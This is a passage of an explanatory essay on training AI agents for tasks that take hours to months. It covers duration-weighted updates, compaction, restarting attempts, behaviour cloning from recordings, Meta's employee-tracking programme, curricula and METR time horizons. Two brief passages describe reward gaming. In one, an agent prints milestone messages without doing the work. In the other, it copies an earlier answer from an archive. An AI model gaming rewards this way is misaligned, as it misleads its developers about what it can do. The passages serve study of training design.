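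A critic is also a second model to train and store. Chen and colleagues avoided one because critics for language models can be slow and inaccurate and use a lot of memory. In a talk, Taylor and Taylor describe how Ross Taylor's team at Meta gave a critic a better start for mathematics in 2023. The team first trained a model to predict whether answers were correct, then used it to initialise the critic. This requires a supply of finished attempts, which a new kind of slow task won't have. The talk presents no results for critics on tasks that take hours.

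### When quick actions crowd out good ones

Overlapping causes a different problem when attempts vary in length. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a small language model (3 billion parameters) on data-science competitions. The model writes a program, the system runs it, and the reward is the accuracy of the program's predictions. Some programs finish in under a second and others take much longer.

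In standard overlapping training, the model quickly abandoned slow programs. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, it settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while a slower method scored 0.65.

Yang and colleagues explain the drift with a simple count. If the policy chooses action a with probability π(a | s) and the action takes time Δt, then a training period of length T yields roughly

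π(a | s) × T / Δt

results for that action. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose a one-minute program with an advantage of 0.1 and a ten-minute program with an advantage of 0.3. In 600 minutes, the formula gives 300 results for the quick program and 30 for the slow one. Multiplied by their advantages, these add up to 30 for the quick program and 9 for the slow one, so training favours the worse program.

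Their correction multiplies each update by the action's duration:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₖ Δtₖ Aₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) ]

The totals become 30 for the quick program and 90 for the slow one, which matches the 1-to-3 ratio of their advantages. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch average to prevent very large updates.

The count is only an approximation. Over a long period, a worker that starts a new program whenever the last one ends would complete equal numbers of quick and slow programs, because it chooses each half the time. The quick program gains an unfair advantage if slow programs hit a time limit, or if the policy has already changed by the time their results arrive. Otherwise, weighting by duration favours slow programs too much.

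In the experiments, the best programs scored a modest 3.85% better on average with the correction than without it. In one competition, the model found gradient boosting, a slower but more accurate method, and its score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Running times still fell during training, partly because good programs often happened to be fast.

Partial credit made a larger difference, improving the best scores by 22%. Previously, a program that failed to load its data received the same reward as one that failed only when saving its answers. Yang and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model insert print statements into each program, such as a message confirming that the data have loaded. A failed program started at −10 and earned 0.1 for each of up to seven milestones, while a working program received its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. Keeping the copy fixed made it harder for the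 agent to learn to print the messages without doing the work, and the low starting score meant the agent would gain little by doing so.

With both changes, the small model outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 that received no further training, by 22% on average across 12 competitions. However, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for one to three days on each competition and scored it by the best of its 128 final programs. They also chose competitions in which the small model could already produce a valid entry. The result shows that repeated practice on a particular problem can produce a good solution to it, but not that it makes a model better at data science in general.

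KLong gives every attempt the same time limit, which avoids some of this bias because almost all attempts last equally long. Within an attempt, the agent still has an incentive to choose experiments that finish before the limit.

### Working beyond the context window

An attempt that lasts days can produce far more text than any context window holds. Taylor and Taylor guess that the reading, notes and thinking behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have filled tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with a context window of a million.

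*Compaction* lets an agent continue past the limit. When the window is nearly full, the agent summarizes its work so far and starts a fresh window with the summary at the top. An agent that compacts after every million tokens would fill 20 windows and write 19 summaries in a 20-million-token attempt.

Reinforcement learning can train the summaries together with the rest of the work, because a summary is also a series of tokens that the agent chose. For example, one attempt's summary might record that a dataset contains duplicates, while another's leaves this out. If the second attempt then wastes three hours on misleading results and scores lower, training makes summaries like the first more likely. But the lower score also makes everything else the agent did in that attempt less likely, so the model needs many such cases to learn which facts to keep. Taylor and Taylor propose this kind of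 training but don't report an experiment.

Unlike compaction, KLong's way of splitting attempts drops older turns without summarising them, though it keeps the paper word for word. Dropping turns works well if the files on the agent's computer contain most of what it needs to know, but it is riskier if an important finding exists only in an earlier message.

An agent can also write notes to files, search its earlier messages or consult an archive of previous attempts. Taylor and Taylor warn that an archive can spoil training. A researcher should build on earlier results, but an agent that finds a previous answer to the same exercise can earn the reward by copying it.

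### Restarting from the middle

A failed attempt may contain only one mistake, near the end. In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a late change could rescue an attempt. They had models answer questions with a search tool, stopped each attempt just before its final answer, and generated 32 new endings for it. The share of attempts with at least one correct ending among the 32 was 10–25% higher than the share answered correctly with a single ending.

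Their training method makes use of such differences:

1. The agent completes several attempts at a question.
2. The system returns to a point near the end of an attempt and lets the agent continue from there again. For hard questions and failed attempts, it moves further back step by step until the result changes or the budget runs out.
3. It keeps only new endings with the opposite result. If the original attempt failed, it looks for an ending that succeeds.
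4. The shared beginning receives the average score of its endings, while each ending receives its own.

Suppose the original ending fails and a new one succeeds. The shared beginning scores 0.5, so it is penalized less for the failure. Training makes the successful ending more likely and the failed one less likely. The method also checks whether a successful attempt could have ended sooner, and leaves unnecessary final steps out of the update.

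On four sets of questions that require several searches, the trained model gave the exact answer 42.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the best earlier method. In simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, it succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for ordinary group-relative training and 90.8% for the strongest alternative in that test. For these tasks, Zhao and colleagues divided each attempt into four segments and restarted only at segment boundaries, because restarting from every step would have taken too much computation. They report that total training time was similar to that of other methods.

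None of these tasks took hours, but on a 12-hour task the method could reduce the agent time for eight attempts from 96 hours to 33, by running one full attempt and then seven new endings from hour nine (12 + 7 × 3). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because the agent still has to complete the first attempt. The wait can also be longer, because the method chooses where to restart after it knows the first result. The new endings would finish at hour 15, while eight full attempts run in parallel would finish by hour 12. And because all eight attempts share their first nine hours, comparing their results can't show whether the agent should have started differently.

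### What a computer environment makes possible

Restarting at hour nine requires an exact copy of the agent's files and running programs from that moment. Making such a copy is practical for code and simulated applications. The system behind KLong can run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once and deletes each one after use.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, chose a travel-planning exercise partly because all its flights, hotels and restaurants are in a local database. The agent can search it without limit, at no charge and with almost no delay, which live booking services would not allow. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 19.7% after imitation learning to 62.8%. Performance fell noticeably when the researchers made the tools fail at random, and an agent working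 with real suppliers and websites would face such failures regularly.

Some slow tasks can be simulated on a computer. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, agents build statistical models and bet on a past season of Premier League football. Each agent starts with a simulated £100,000, and every leading model the company tested lost money on average. Agents could train on past seasons, much as Amazon's ordering agent trained on past demand.

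A chain of shops could use only some of these methods. It could open branches at staggered dates, update the agent while they trade, and use a critic to estimate each shop's annual profit from its first few months. It could not reset a shop to its ninth month and continue differently from there, or test 16 agents on the same street with the same customers.

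## Can recordings of people at work replace the agent's own attempts?

A chain of shops can't rerun a year of trading, but its managers have already worked through many such years. If the chain had recorded their work, it could train an agent on the recordings by behaviour cloning. Suppose a project takes a month, or 160 working hours, and the person takes one recorded action a minute. The recording contains 9,600 actions to predict, whereas an agent that attempted the project itself would get one final score. If 1,000 employees each record one project at the same time, the company has 1,000 month-long trajectories after a month.

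Actions within one project have a lot in common, so an agent learns less from 9,600 predictions about one person's work than from the same number spread across many people. How much it can learn also depends on the kind of record it gets.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product, such as a report or a program | The result, sometimes with the original request | The order of the work, the sources and the rejected versions |
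| Edit history | A series of saved versions | What the person read or tried between saves |
| Screen and keystroke recording | The screen, clicks and key presses | Thoughts, conversations away from the computer, notes on paper |
| Recording with spoken or written reasons | The same, plus an explanation of the choices | Reasons the person forgot, took for granted or made up afterwards |

A finished report can teach a model to write similar reports, but it doesn't record the actions that produced it. The original request can also be used as a task for the agent, with a judge comparing the agent's report with the person's, but the agent still has to make its own attempts.

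### How copying errors add up

An agent that copies people may make one unusual choice and reach a situation that no recording contains, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the resulting loss in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it, apart from a constant factor, as

loss ≤ R × T × ε

The loss is how much less reward the agent earns on average than the person it copies. R is the highest total reward an attempt can earn, and T is the number of decisions. ε is the agent's error rate, the share of decisions where it would choose differently from the person in situations the person reached.

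Suppose ε is 0.0001, T is 1,000 and each step can earn 1 point, so R is 1,000. The bound allows a loss of 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 100 points. If errors did not compound and each lost only the point for its own step, the loss would be 0.1 points. Because R grows with T in this example, the bound grows with the square of the task's length. At 10,000 steps and the same error rate, the agent could lose all 10,000 points.

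An agent that never recovers from an error would have an expected loss of about half this bound. It has a 9.5% chance of making an error in 1,000 steps, and an error at a random point loses about 500 points on average, so the expected loss is about 48 points. With a single pass-or-fail score, R is 1 and the bound is only 0.1, a fall of 10 percentage points in the success rate.

Foster and colleagues prove that the penalty for length can disappear altogether. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, their limit is

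loss ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear, so with R = 1, a million possible policies and δ = 5%, about 1,400 recordings limit the loss to 0.1 whether each contains 100 decisions or 100,000.

This is possible because the agent and the expert see the same situations until they first choose differently. A policy that would depart from the expert's choices in one attempt out of ten therefore fails to match about one recording in ten, however long the recordings are. The chance that such a policy matches all of 100 recordings is 0.003%. The example above kept ε fixed, but Foster and colleagues' result implies that ε falls as recordings get longer, because each one contains more actions to learn from.

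The result depends on several conditions:

- Training maximises the logarithm of the probability of each recorded action, as training for language models normally does. The older analysis covered methods that simply count wrong actions.
- The agent uses the same parameters at every step. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, the amount to learn would grow with the task.
- One of the possible policies matches the expert exactly.
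- The expert is consistent. If the expert's choices vary, the limit falls only with the square root of n, so reducing it to a tenth can take 100 times as many recordings. When every step earns its own reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. The gap between agent and expert did not grow with the number of steps. In a simplified test with generated text, the gap was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear.

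The formula predicts the effect of length better than it predicts the total number of recordings needed. Taken literally, it implies that a network with a billion 16-bit weights would need nearly a trillion recordings, because the network can represent so many policies. Office work probably also breaks some of the formula's conditions. Two managers may answer the same request differently, and a manager may act on a phone call that the recording doesn't include, so no policy based on the recording can match those choices exactly.

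### Asking the expert about the agent's own situations

In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent attempts the task, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The agent is then retrained on the original recordings plus these answers, and tries again. This gives the agent examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

The benefit depends on how easily the expert could recover from one bad action. Foster and colleagues use μ for the most points that one such action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In DAgger's guarantee, μ replaces R, so if μ is 1 point in the 1,000-step example, the bound falls from 100 points to 0.1. The guarantee is no better if one bad action can ruin the whole project, because μ is then as large as R.

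Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the conditions above, no method of asking the expert beats ordinary cloning for every set of possible policies. They still expect asking the expert to help in practice, because real experts and networks don't satisfy all the conditions.

On slow tasks, DAgger brings back some of the waiting that recordings avoid, because the agent has to reach a situation before anyone can comment on it. Ten successive rounds of three-month attempts would take 30 months, still far less than the 125 years of the illustrative training run. The expert would also need 160 hours to judge 9,600 decisions at a minute each, as long as it takes to do the project. A version that recorded only the moments when a person steps in to correct the agent would take less of the expert's time.

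### Recordings of Minecraft

*Video PreTraining* (2022) was an early large-scale test, using the computer game Minecraft. OpenAI researchers paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train a model to identify which action a player had taken at each moment of a video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model can also use the frames that follow. The model then labelled 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and the researchers used the labelled video for behaviour cloning.

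The agent learned to cut down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 1,000 actions. It then learned through reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. It succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward, because it practically never completed even the early steps.

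During reinforcement learning, the agent also had to keep skills it could not yet use. It had seen people smelt iron, for example, but first needed to learn to collect the materials. The researchers penalized it for moving too far from the imitation-trained policy so that it would not forget these later skills.

Minecraft suited this approach because players had already published a lot of video, whereas few people publish recordings of long office tasks such as a month of accounting. The researchers could also run as many practice attempts in the game as their budget allowed, so the experiment doesn't show how far an agent could get with recordings and only a few attempts.

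### Recordings of people using computers

For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of ordinary computer work. Contributors installed a program that ran in the background and recorded their screen, mouse and keyboard, along with a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen. The published set contains 22,625 tasks from more than 140 applications and 190 websites, with an average of 18.6 steps per task.

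A task of this size can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals. Wang and colleagues merged them into larger actions, such as one click or one line of typed text, and paired each action with the screen just before it. The screen just before a click can show where to click, because the pointer is already on the button, so for clicks they used an image from before the mouse started moving.

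Training on these pairs alone gave poor results. Wang and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an explanation for each recorded action, describing the screen, the earlier steps and the plan. They tested the agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks with automatic checks, and on a corrected version of it.

| Model and training | Success rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| About 27,000 recordings, actions only | 4.4% | OSWorld |
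| About 27,000 recordings with written reasoning | 18.5% | OSWorld |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before this training | 5.0% | Corrected version |
| The same 72-billion-parameter model after training | 45.0% | Corrected version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model in 2025 | 61.4% | Corrected version |

Adding the reasoning made a large difference, although the improved recipe also changed the mix of training data and how the model received earlier steps. The 45.0% is even harder to attribute to human recordings, because that model's training also included general text and images and 8,000 attempts by OpenAI's o3 working with another model. Wang and colleagues' result therefore shows the value of combining human actions with other models' knowledge, but not how far the recordings alone would have taken the agent.

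Increasing the number of recordings made on Ubuntu, the operating system that OSWorld uses, from 3,000 to 10,000 raised average performance on three tests by 72%. Increasing the number made on Windows and macOS from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. Both gains work out to roughly 40% for each doubling of the data. Recordings from one operating system also helped on the others, though less than recordings from the same system.

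For comparison, 10,000 recordings of month-long projects would contain more than 800 years of work. A very large employer could collect that much from a common job in a month or two, but too few people have founded a successful airline for anyone to collect it from them. The tasks in *OpenCUA* were also far too short to test whether the improvement would continue over a month of work.

*OpenCUA* keeps only one image per action, so it leaves out what happens on the screen between actions. The newer dataset *CUA-Suite* (2026) instead provides 55 hours of continuous video of people using desktop software. The video between actions could matter when someone adjusts an action while watching its effect, such as when dragging an object into position in a drawing program.

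### Combining imitation with practice

On slow tasks, imitation may be most useful for reducing the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose imitation raises an agent's success rate on a task from 1% to 20%. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both a success and a failure then rises from 15% to 97%, so the agent can learn from more than six times as many groups during reinforcement learning.

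Real success rates vary a lot from task to task. One of Wang and colleagues' smaller models solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in one attempt and 39.2% in at least one of 16 attempts, with a limit of 50 steps. The second figure would have been 96% if every task had the same 18.4% chance of success. The model failed all 16 attempts on about 61% of the tasks, so those would have provided no success to learn from, even though it had already learned from nearly 28,000 recordings.

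How much each method contributes also depends on the task. Reinforcement learning more than tripled the success rate that the travel-planning agent had reached through imitation, but it accounted for only 28% of KLong's improvement. The travel planner needed only a local database to practise, whereas KLong's attempts took hours.

*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier for computer use by running imitation, reinforcement learning and testing through the same software. It includes more than 30,000 tasks with automatic checks, and the researchers report that both kinds of training improve openly available models. It also offers a cheaper substitute for OSWorld's virtual computers. A company training an agent to deal with its own suppliers would have to build such a substitute itself, or limit practice to a few real cases.

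### Meta's recordings of its employees

A large company could collect recordings much faster than a research group. If it recorded 10,000 employees for seven hours each, it would have 70,000 hours in one day, as much as the Minecraft agent learned from. Meta started such a programme, the Model Capability Initiative, in April 2026.

iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, which carries a Reuters report on internal memos, describes software that ran on the computers of Meta employees in the United States. It recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and occasionally took screenshots. Meta wanted to improve its models at simple actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. It promised to protect sensitive content and not to use the data to assess employees' performance.

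Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a more ambitious goal in which agents do most of the work, employees direct and correct them, and the agents learn from those corrections. This would resemble DAgger, with the advantage that employees would comment only where they saw a problem.

If the pictures were taken only occasionally, many clicks may have had no picture showing what the employee clicked on. A model can't learn which menu option to choose if the last picture was taken before the menu opened. Wang and colleagues avoided this by recording continuous video and picking out the relevant frames afterwards, but video captures more private information.

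More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Employees could not opt out at first, and many worried that the software would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from May, and some employees feared that they were helping to build their own replacements.

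In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, although Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Pauses protect privacy, but if people pause the recording for salary negotiations or legal disputes, an agent gets no examples of how to handle them.

Later that month, an engineer found that employees throughout the company could access the collected data. The exposure affected 45,000 database tables, according to a security notice quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables included private conversations and information about employees' performance. Meta said it had no sign that employees had accessed the data improperly. It suspended the programme the same month (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing'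 employee tracking program*, 2026), and the suspension was still in force in September (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Meta said that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

Meta has published no results, so it is unclear whether the recordings improved any model. NDTV reports that in July a Meta manager said the company had not used the recordings to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff they had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true, for example if researchers tested the data on smaller models.

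### Buying other people's work

OpenAI and the company Handshake AI asked contractors for real files from work they had done in past and current jobs, including code and presentations, along with the original requests, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report by WIRED. The article gives both training and evaluation as purposes. Files like these are better suited to evaluation, or to setting tasks for reinforcement learning, because they contain the result of the work but not the steps.

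Consent is more complicated here than at Meta, because a contractor may agree to share a file that belongs to a former employer. OpenAI provided a tool to help contractors remove confidential information, but they may not know which details are confidential. A presentation can reveal a client's plans even after every name has been removed. Recordings of live work raise a similar problem, because they can show messages from colleagues and customers. Contributors to *OpenCUA* signed consent forms and could review their recordings before submitting them, but they could not consent on behalf of other people whose messages appeared on the screen.

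Some start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Scale AI built its business on collecting data about work processes from contractors, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in 2025.

The cost of recordings depends mainly on whether people would have done the work anyway. OpenAI paid its Minecraft players $20 an hour, so 2,000 hours cost about $40,000. If a professional is paid $100 an hour, a 160-hour project done only to train the agent would cost $16,000, and 10,000 such projects would cost $160 million. Recording projects that employees are already doing adds only the cost of software, storage and checking, which helps explain why Meta tried it.

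Paying for demonstrations also gives contractors a reason to fake them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A contractor can finish faster this way, but the developer then pays for human expertise and gets what a model could already do. Faking is harder to hide in a screen recording than in a finished file, although a contractor could still read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in.

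### Missing reasons, rare mistakes and the limits of skill

Recordings don't show why a person chose an action, and an explanation added later may be wrong. In *OpenCUA*, the model that wrote the explanations already knew which action the person had taken, so it could always find a plausible reason. Suppose a shop manager cancels an order because a supplier phoned to warn her about a faulty batch. A model that sees only the screen might write that she cancelled because stock was already high. An agent trained on this explanation would learn to cancel orders whenever stock is high. On a computer task of 18 steps, most of the relevant information is on the screen, so invented reasons probably do less harm than in a long business project.

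Asking the manager would give a better explanation, but it takes time. She could record a few sentences at the end of each day about her main decisions and leave routine clicks unexplained. Even then, she may be unable to explain some of her judgments, such as why a particular customer seemed unreliable.

Recordings of good workers also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. An expert who makes one mistake in 1,000 actions makes about ten in a month-long project of 9,600 actions, while an agent with a 1% error rate makes 96. The agent may also make different kinds of mistakes, such as clicking just outside a button and continuing as if the click had worked.

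Wang and colleagues kept demonstrations that contained mistakes, which earlier datasets often excluded. A model found faulty actions by comparing the screen before and after each action. The researchers did not train the agent to copy those actions, but they did train it on the later steps, along with an explanation of what had gone wrong. Contributors didn't have to start again after a wrong click, which made the data cheaper to collect.

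The trained agents still recovered poorly from mistakes. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps raised the largest model's success rate only from 44.9% to 45.0%. Wang and colleagues explain that most tasks needed fewer than 50 steps, but also that agents often missed their mistakes or repeated the same actions until they ran out of steps. Small differences could also change the result. A smaller model that always chose its most likely response solved 20.1% of tasks in a single run but 38.6% in at least one of 16 runs whose starting conditions differed only in details such as the date.

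Behaviour cloning trains an agent to match people, so it doesn't directly train it to do better than them. The agent can still beat the average person by avoiding mistakes that only some people make. Suppose 11 buyers have faced each kind of decision, with two options each time, and each buyer chose correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that copies the frequency of their choices will also be right 70% of the time, while one that always takes the most common choice will be right 92% of the time. But if all the buyers order too much before the holidays, both agents will too.

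Selecting the recordings with the best results, as in offline reinforcement learning, can raise the standard further. On a slow task, though, some of the best results will be due to luck. Neither method can show whether a strategy that none of the managers tried would earn more. Unless there is a reliable simulator or early measurement, someone has to try the strategy in a shop and wait for the result.

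## Does training on short tasks prepare an agent for long ones?

If an agent could learn to run a shop by practising other tasks, it wouldn't have to try out every strategy in a real one. According to Dwarkesh Patel, AI companies are betting on this kind of learning. They train models on millions of checkable tasks and expect them to learn general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. A model with those skills could do work it never had a chance to practise.

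The bet allows for very wasteful training, because a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Supporters care more about how fast a model learns during a single task by reading what happens. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become useful. If a context window could hold six months of experience, a model might become useful in the same way, without any change to its weights.

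Patel doubts that the skills will carry over to business, law and politics, where an agent can learn much of what it needs only from real cases. For that to happen, a model trained on computer exercises would have to give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than his own judgement, or build SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. Patel also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel suggests that if skills transfer poorly from short contexts to long ones, they may transfer even less well from office tasks to founding a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark and calls the question open.

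In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert expects researchers to keep extending present methods to more data and subjects. He is slightly pessimistic about training directly on tasks whose results take hours or days to arrive, because this resembles complex robotics, where training on the final result alone is not the leading method.

Lambert's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web at length and writes a report. OpenAI said it had trained the system on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same methods as for o1. Lambert infers that this training made the model more reliable at the individual steps of a long search, and that prompting and a longer running time let it complete the whole search. If he is right, Deep Research is a case where training on short tasks prepared an agent for long ones, but his evidence is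 a few sentences in a product announcement.

### Chains of school problems

*h1* tests the idea on a small scale by joining primary-school maths problems into chains and rewarding the model only if the last answer is right. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which gives $10. In the next problem, a wallet costs ten times that answer, and the buyer is $5 short. The third problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year.

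The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared it with models trained with the same amount of computing on only one length. The table shows the percentage of chains each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
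| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually, from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems hardly helped with chains. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of pairs, but the untrained model solved only 35.1%. *h1* explains the gap with an extra factor:

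chance of solving a pair = p × p × σ

Here p is the chance of solving a single problem, and σ is how reliably the model keeps track of the first answer and uses it in the second problem. The results imply that σ was 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after gradual training. Carrying an answer forward therefore seems to be a separate skill, which the model learned only by practising it. Part of the gap may instead arise because inserting one answer into the next problem can produce awkward numbers.

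Gradual training also helped with chains longer than any in training, although the model still failed almost 98% of the chains of eight. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with 30 questions, its score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half correct answers to three. Ordinary training on single problems raised the score to 6.9%. Gradual training also raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Performance on geometry fell slightly after gradual training.

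*h1* also gives a theoretical argument for lengthening tasks gradually. Because errors compound, a model that starts with full-length attempts has almost no successes to learn from. A gradual curriculum trains the model on the first step until it is very reliable, then on the first two, and so on. To reach a 50% success rate on a 100-step task, the model has to reach about 99.3% on each step before moving on. At every stage, at least half of the attempts then get as far as the new step.

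Near that level of reliability, the number of attempts needed per update grows only in proportion to the task's length. A task with ten times as many steps needs ten times as many attempts per update and ten times as many stages, or about 100 times as many attempts in total if the number of updates per stage stays the same. With training on full-length attempts from the start, the number needed would grow exponentially with the task's length.

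For simplicity, the proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, that a single wrong step ruins the attempt, and that a program can check a shortened version of the task at every length. It also assumes that practice on shorter chains cannot improve the extra skill that a longer chain requires, so it supports working up to the full length rather than stopping early and hoping for transfer. For a shop, the last stage of such a curriculum would still take a year.

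In the experiment, training transferred to longer tasks better than this assumption implies. Training on chains of up to three problems raised the success rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, and adding chains of four to the training raised it only to 18.2%. The researchers also found that they could use fewer long examples if they used more computing power for training. That would help a developer who has few long tasks to train on, but not necessarily one whose agent takes a long time over each attempt.

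### Thinking for longer than in training

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short stretches of reasoning and tested it on much longer reasoning. The model uses a form of compaction in which it works on a problem for up to 16,000 tokens, then starts again from a summary of a paragraph or two. It can repeat this as often as its budget allows, and no single stretch is longer than those in training.

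During training, the model goes through three such rounds on each problem. The system then picks two of the summaries, has the model make eight attempts from each, and rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. It also stores summaries as starting points for later training, so the model can practise the tenth round of a problem without repeating the first nine.

The main model had 4 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics. The table compares its scores on a mathematics competition from November 2025 and on FrontierScience, a set of problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

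| Training and method | Competition mathematics | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one stretch | 39.8% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one stretch | 48.3% | 21.5% |
| Original model with summaries | 56.7% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with summaries | 60.2% | 33.5% |
| Training with summaries, then using them | 66.3% | 34.1% |

For these scores, the model could reason for up to 192,000 tokens in mathematics and 256,000 in science when it used summaries. With 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length of a single stretch of reasoning in training, the trained model reached almost 70% in mathematics.

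Much of this improvement required no training. Using summaries added 16.9 points to the original model's mathematics score, and training with them added another 9.6. In science, the model trained with summaries scored only 0.6 points higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when both used summaries. Some of the ability to work for longer therefore comes from organising the work well, and both kinds of mathematics training seem to have helped with science.

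The trained model also solved nearly 35% of the problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, succeeding in at least one of 16 attempts with 256,000 tokens each. When the original used the same procedure, it solved 20%. *QED-Nano* (2026) applied the method to writing proofs and found that training was faster and more stable than with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, models trained by the two methods did about equally well when they worked for only a single stretch.

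Each stretch must be long enough for the model to produce an answer that a program can check. When Wu and colleagues cut the stretches to 4,000 tokens, nearly half ended too early and performance fell substantially. They acknowledge that the reward also discourages exploration that helps only later, because each stretch is rewarded for its own answer. An agent running a shop may spend most of its first month on such exploration. The shop also changes while the agent works, unlike a mathematical problem.

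### METR's time horizon

Leading commercial models can now complete much longer tasks than they could three years ago, which may look like evidence that training on short tasks prepares them for long ones. The best-known measure is the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and few longer ones has a 50% time horizon of four hours.

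METR's measurements rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first two figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and METR later corrected the values for recent models downward by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the test can't show at what length the model would start to fail.

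A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them far sooner. You also can't infer from it how long the model's attempts were during training. Suppose one developer trains only on exercises that take people an hour, another trains on exercises that take two days, and both reach a horizon of 16 hours. Only the first result would be evidence of transfer from short tasks to long ones. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart, because leading companies don't publish a full list of their training tasks. Better pre-training and better software for managing an agent's notes could also raise the horizon.

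Most of METR's tasks involve software, so developers can train directly on similar work, which is much harder to do for a court case or an election.

OpenAI's results on its own research work are also hard to interpret. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so those successes don't show what the agents could have finished alone. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

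### A season of betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), General Reasoning's football-betting simulation, comes closer to running a business because each decision affects the money available for the next. It gave agents past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 Premier League season. Over 120 matchdays, the agents built statistical models and placed bets, receiving new results after each matchday. A season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

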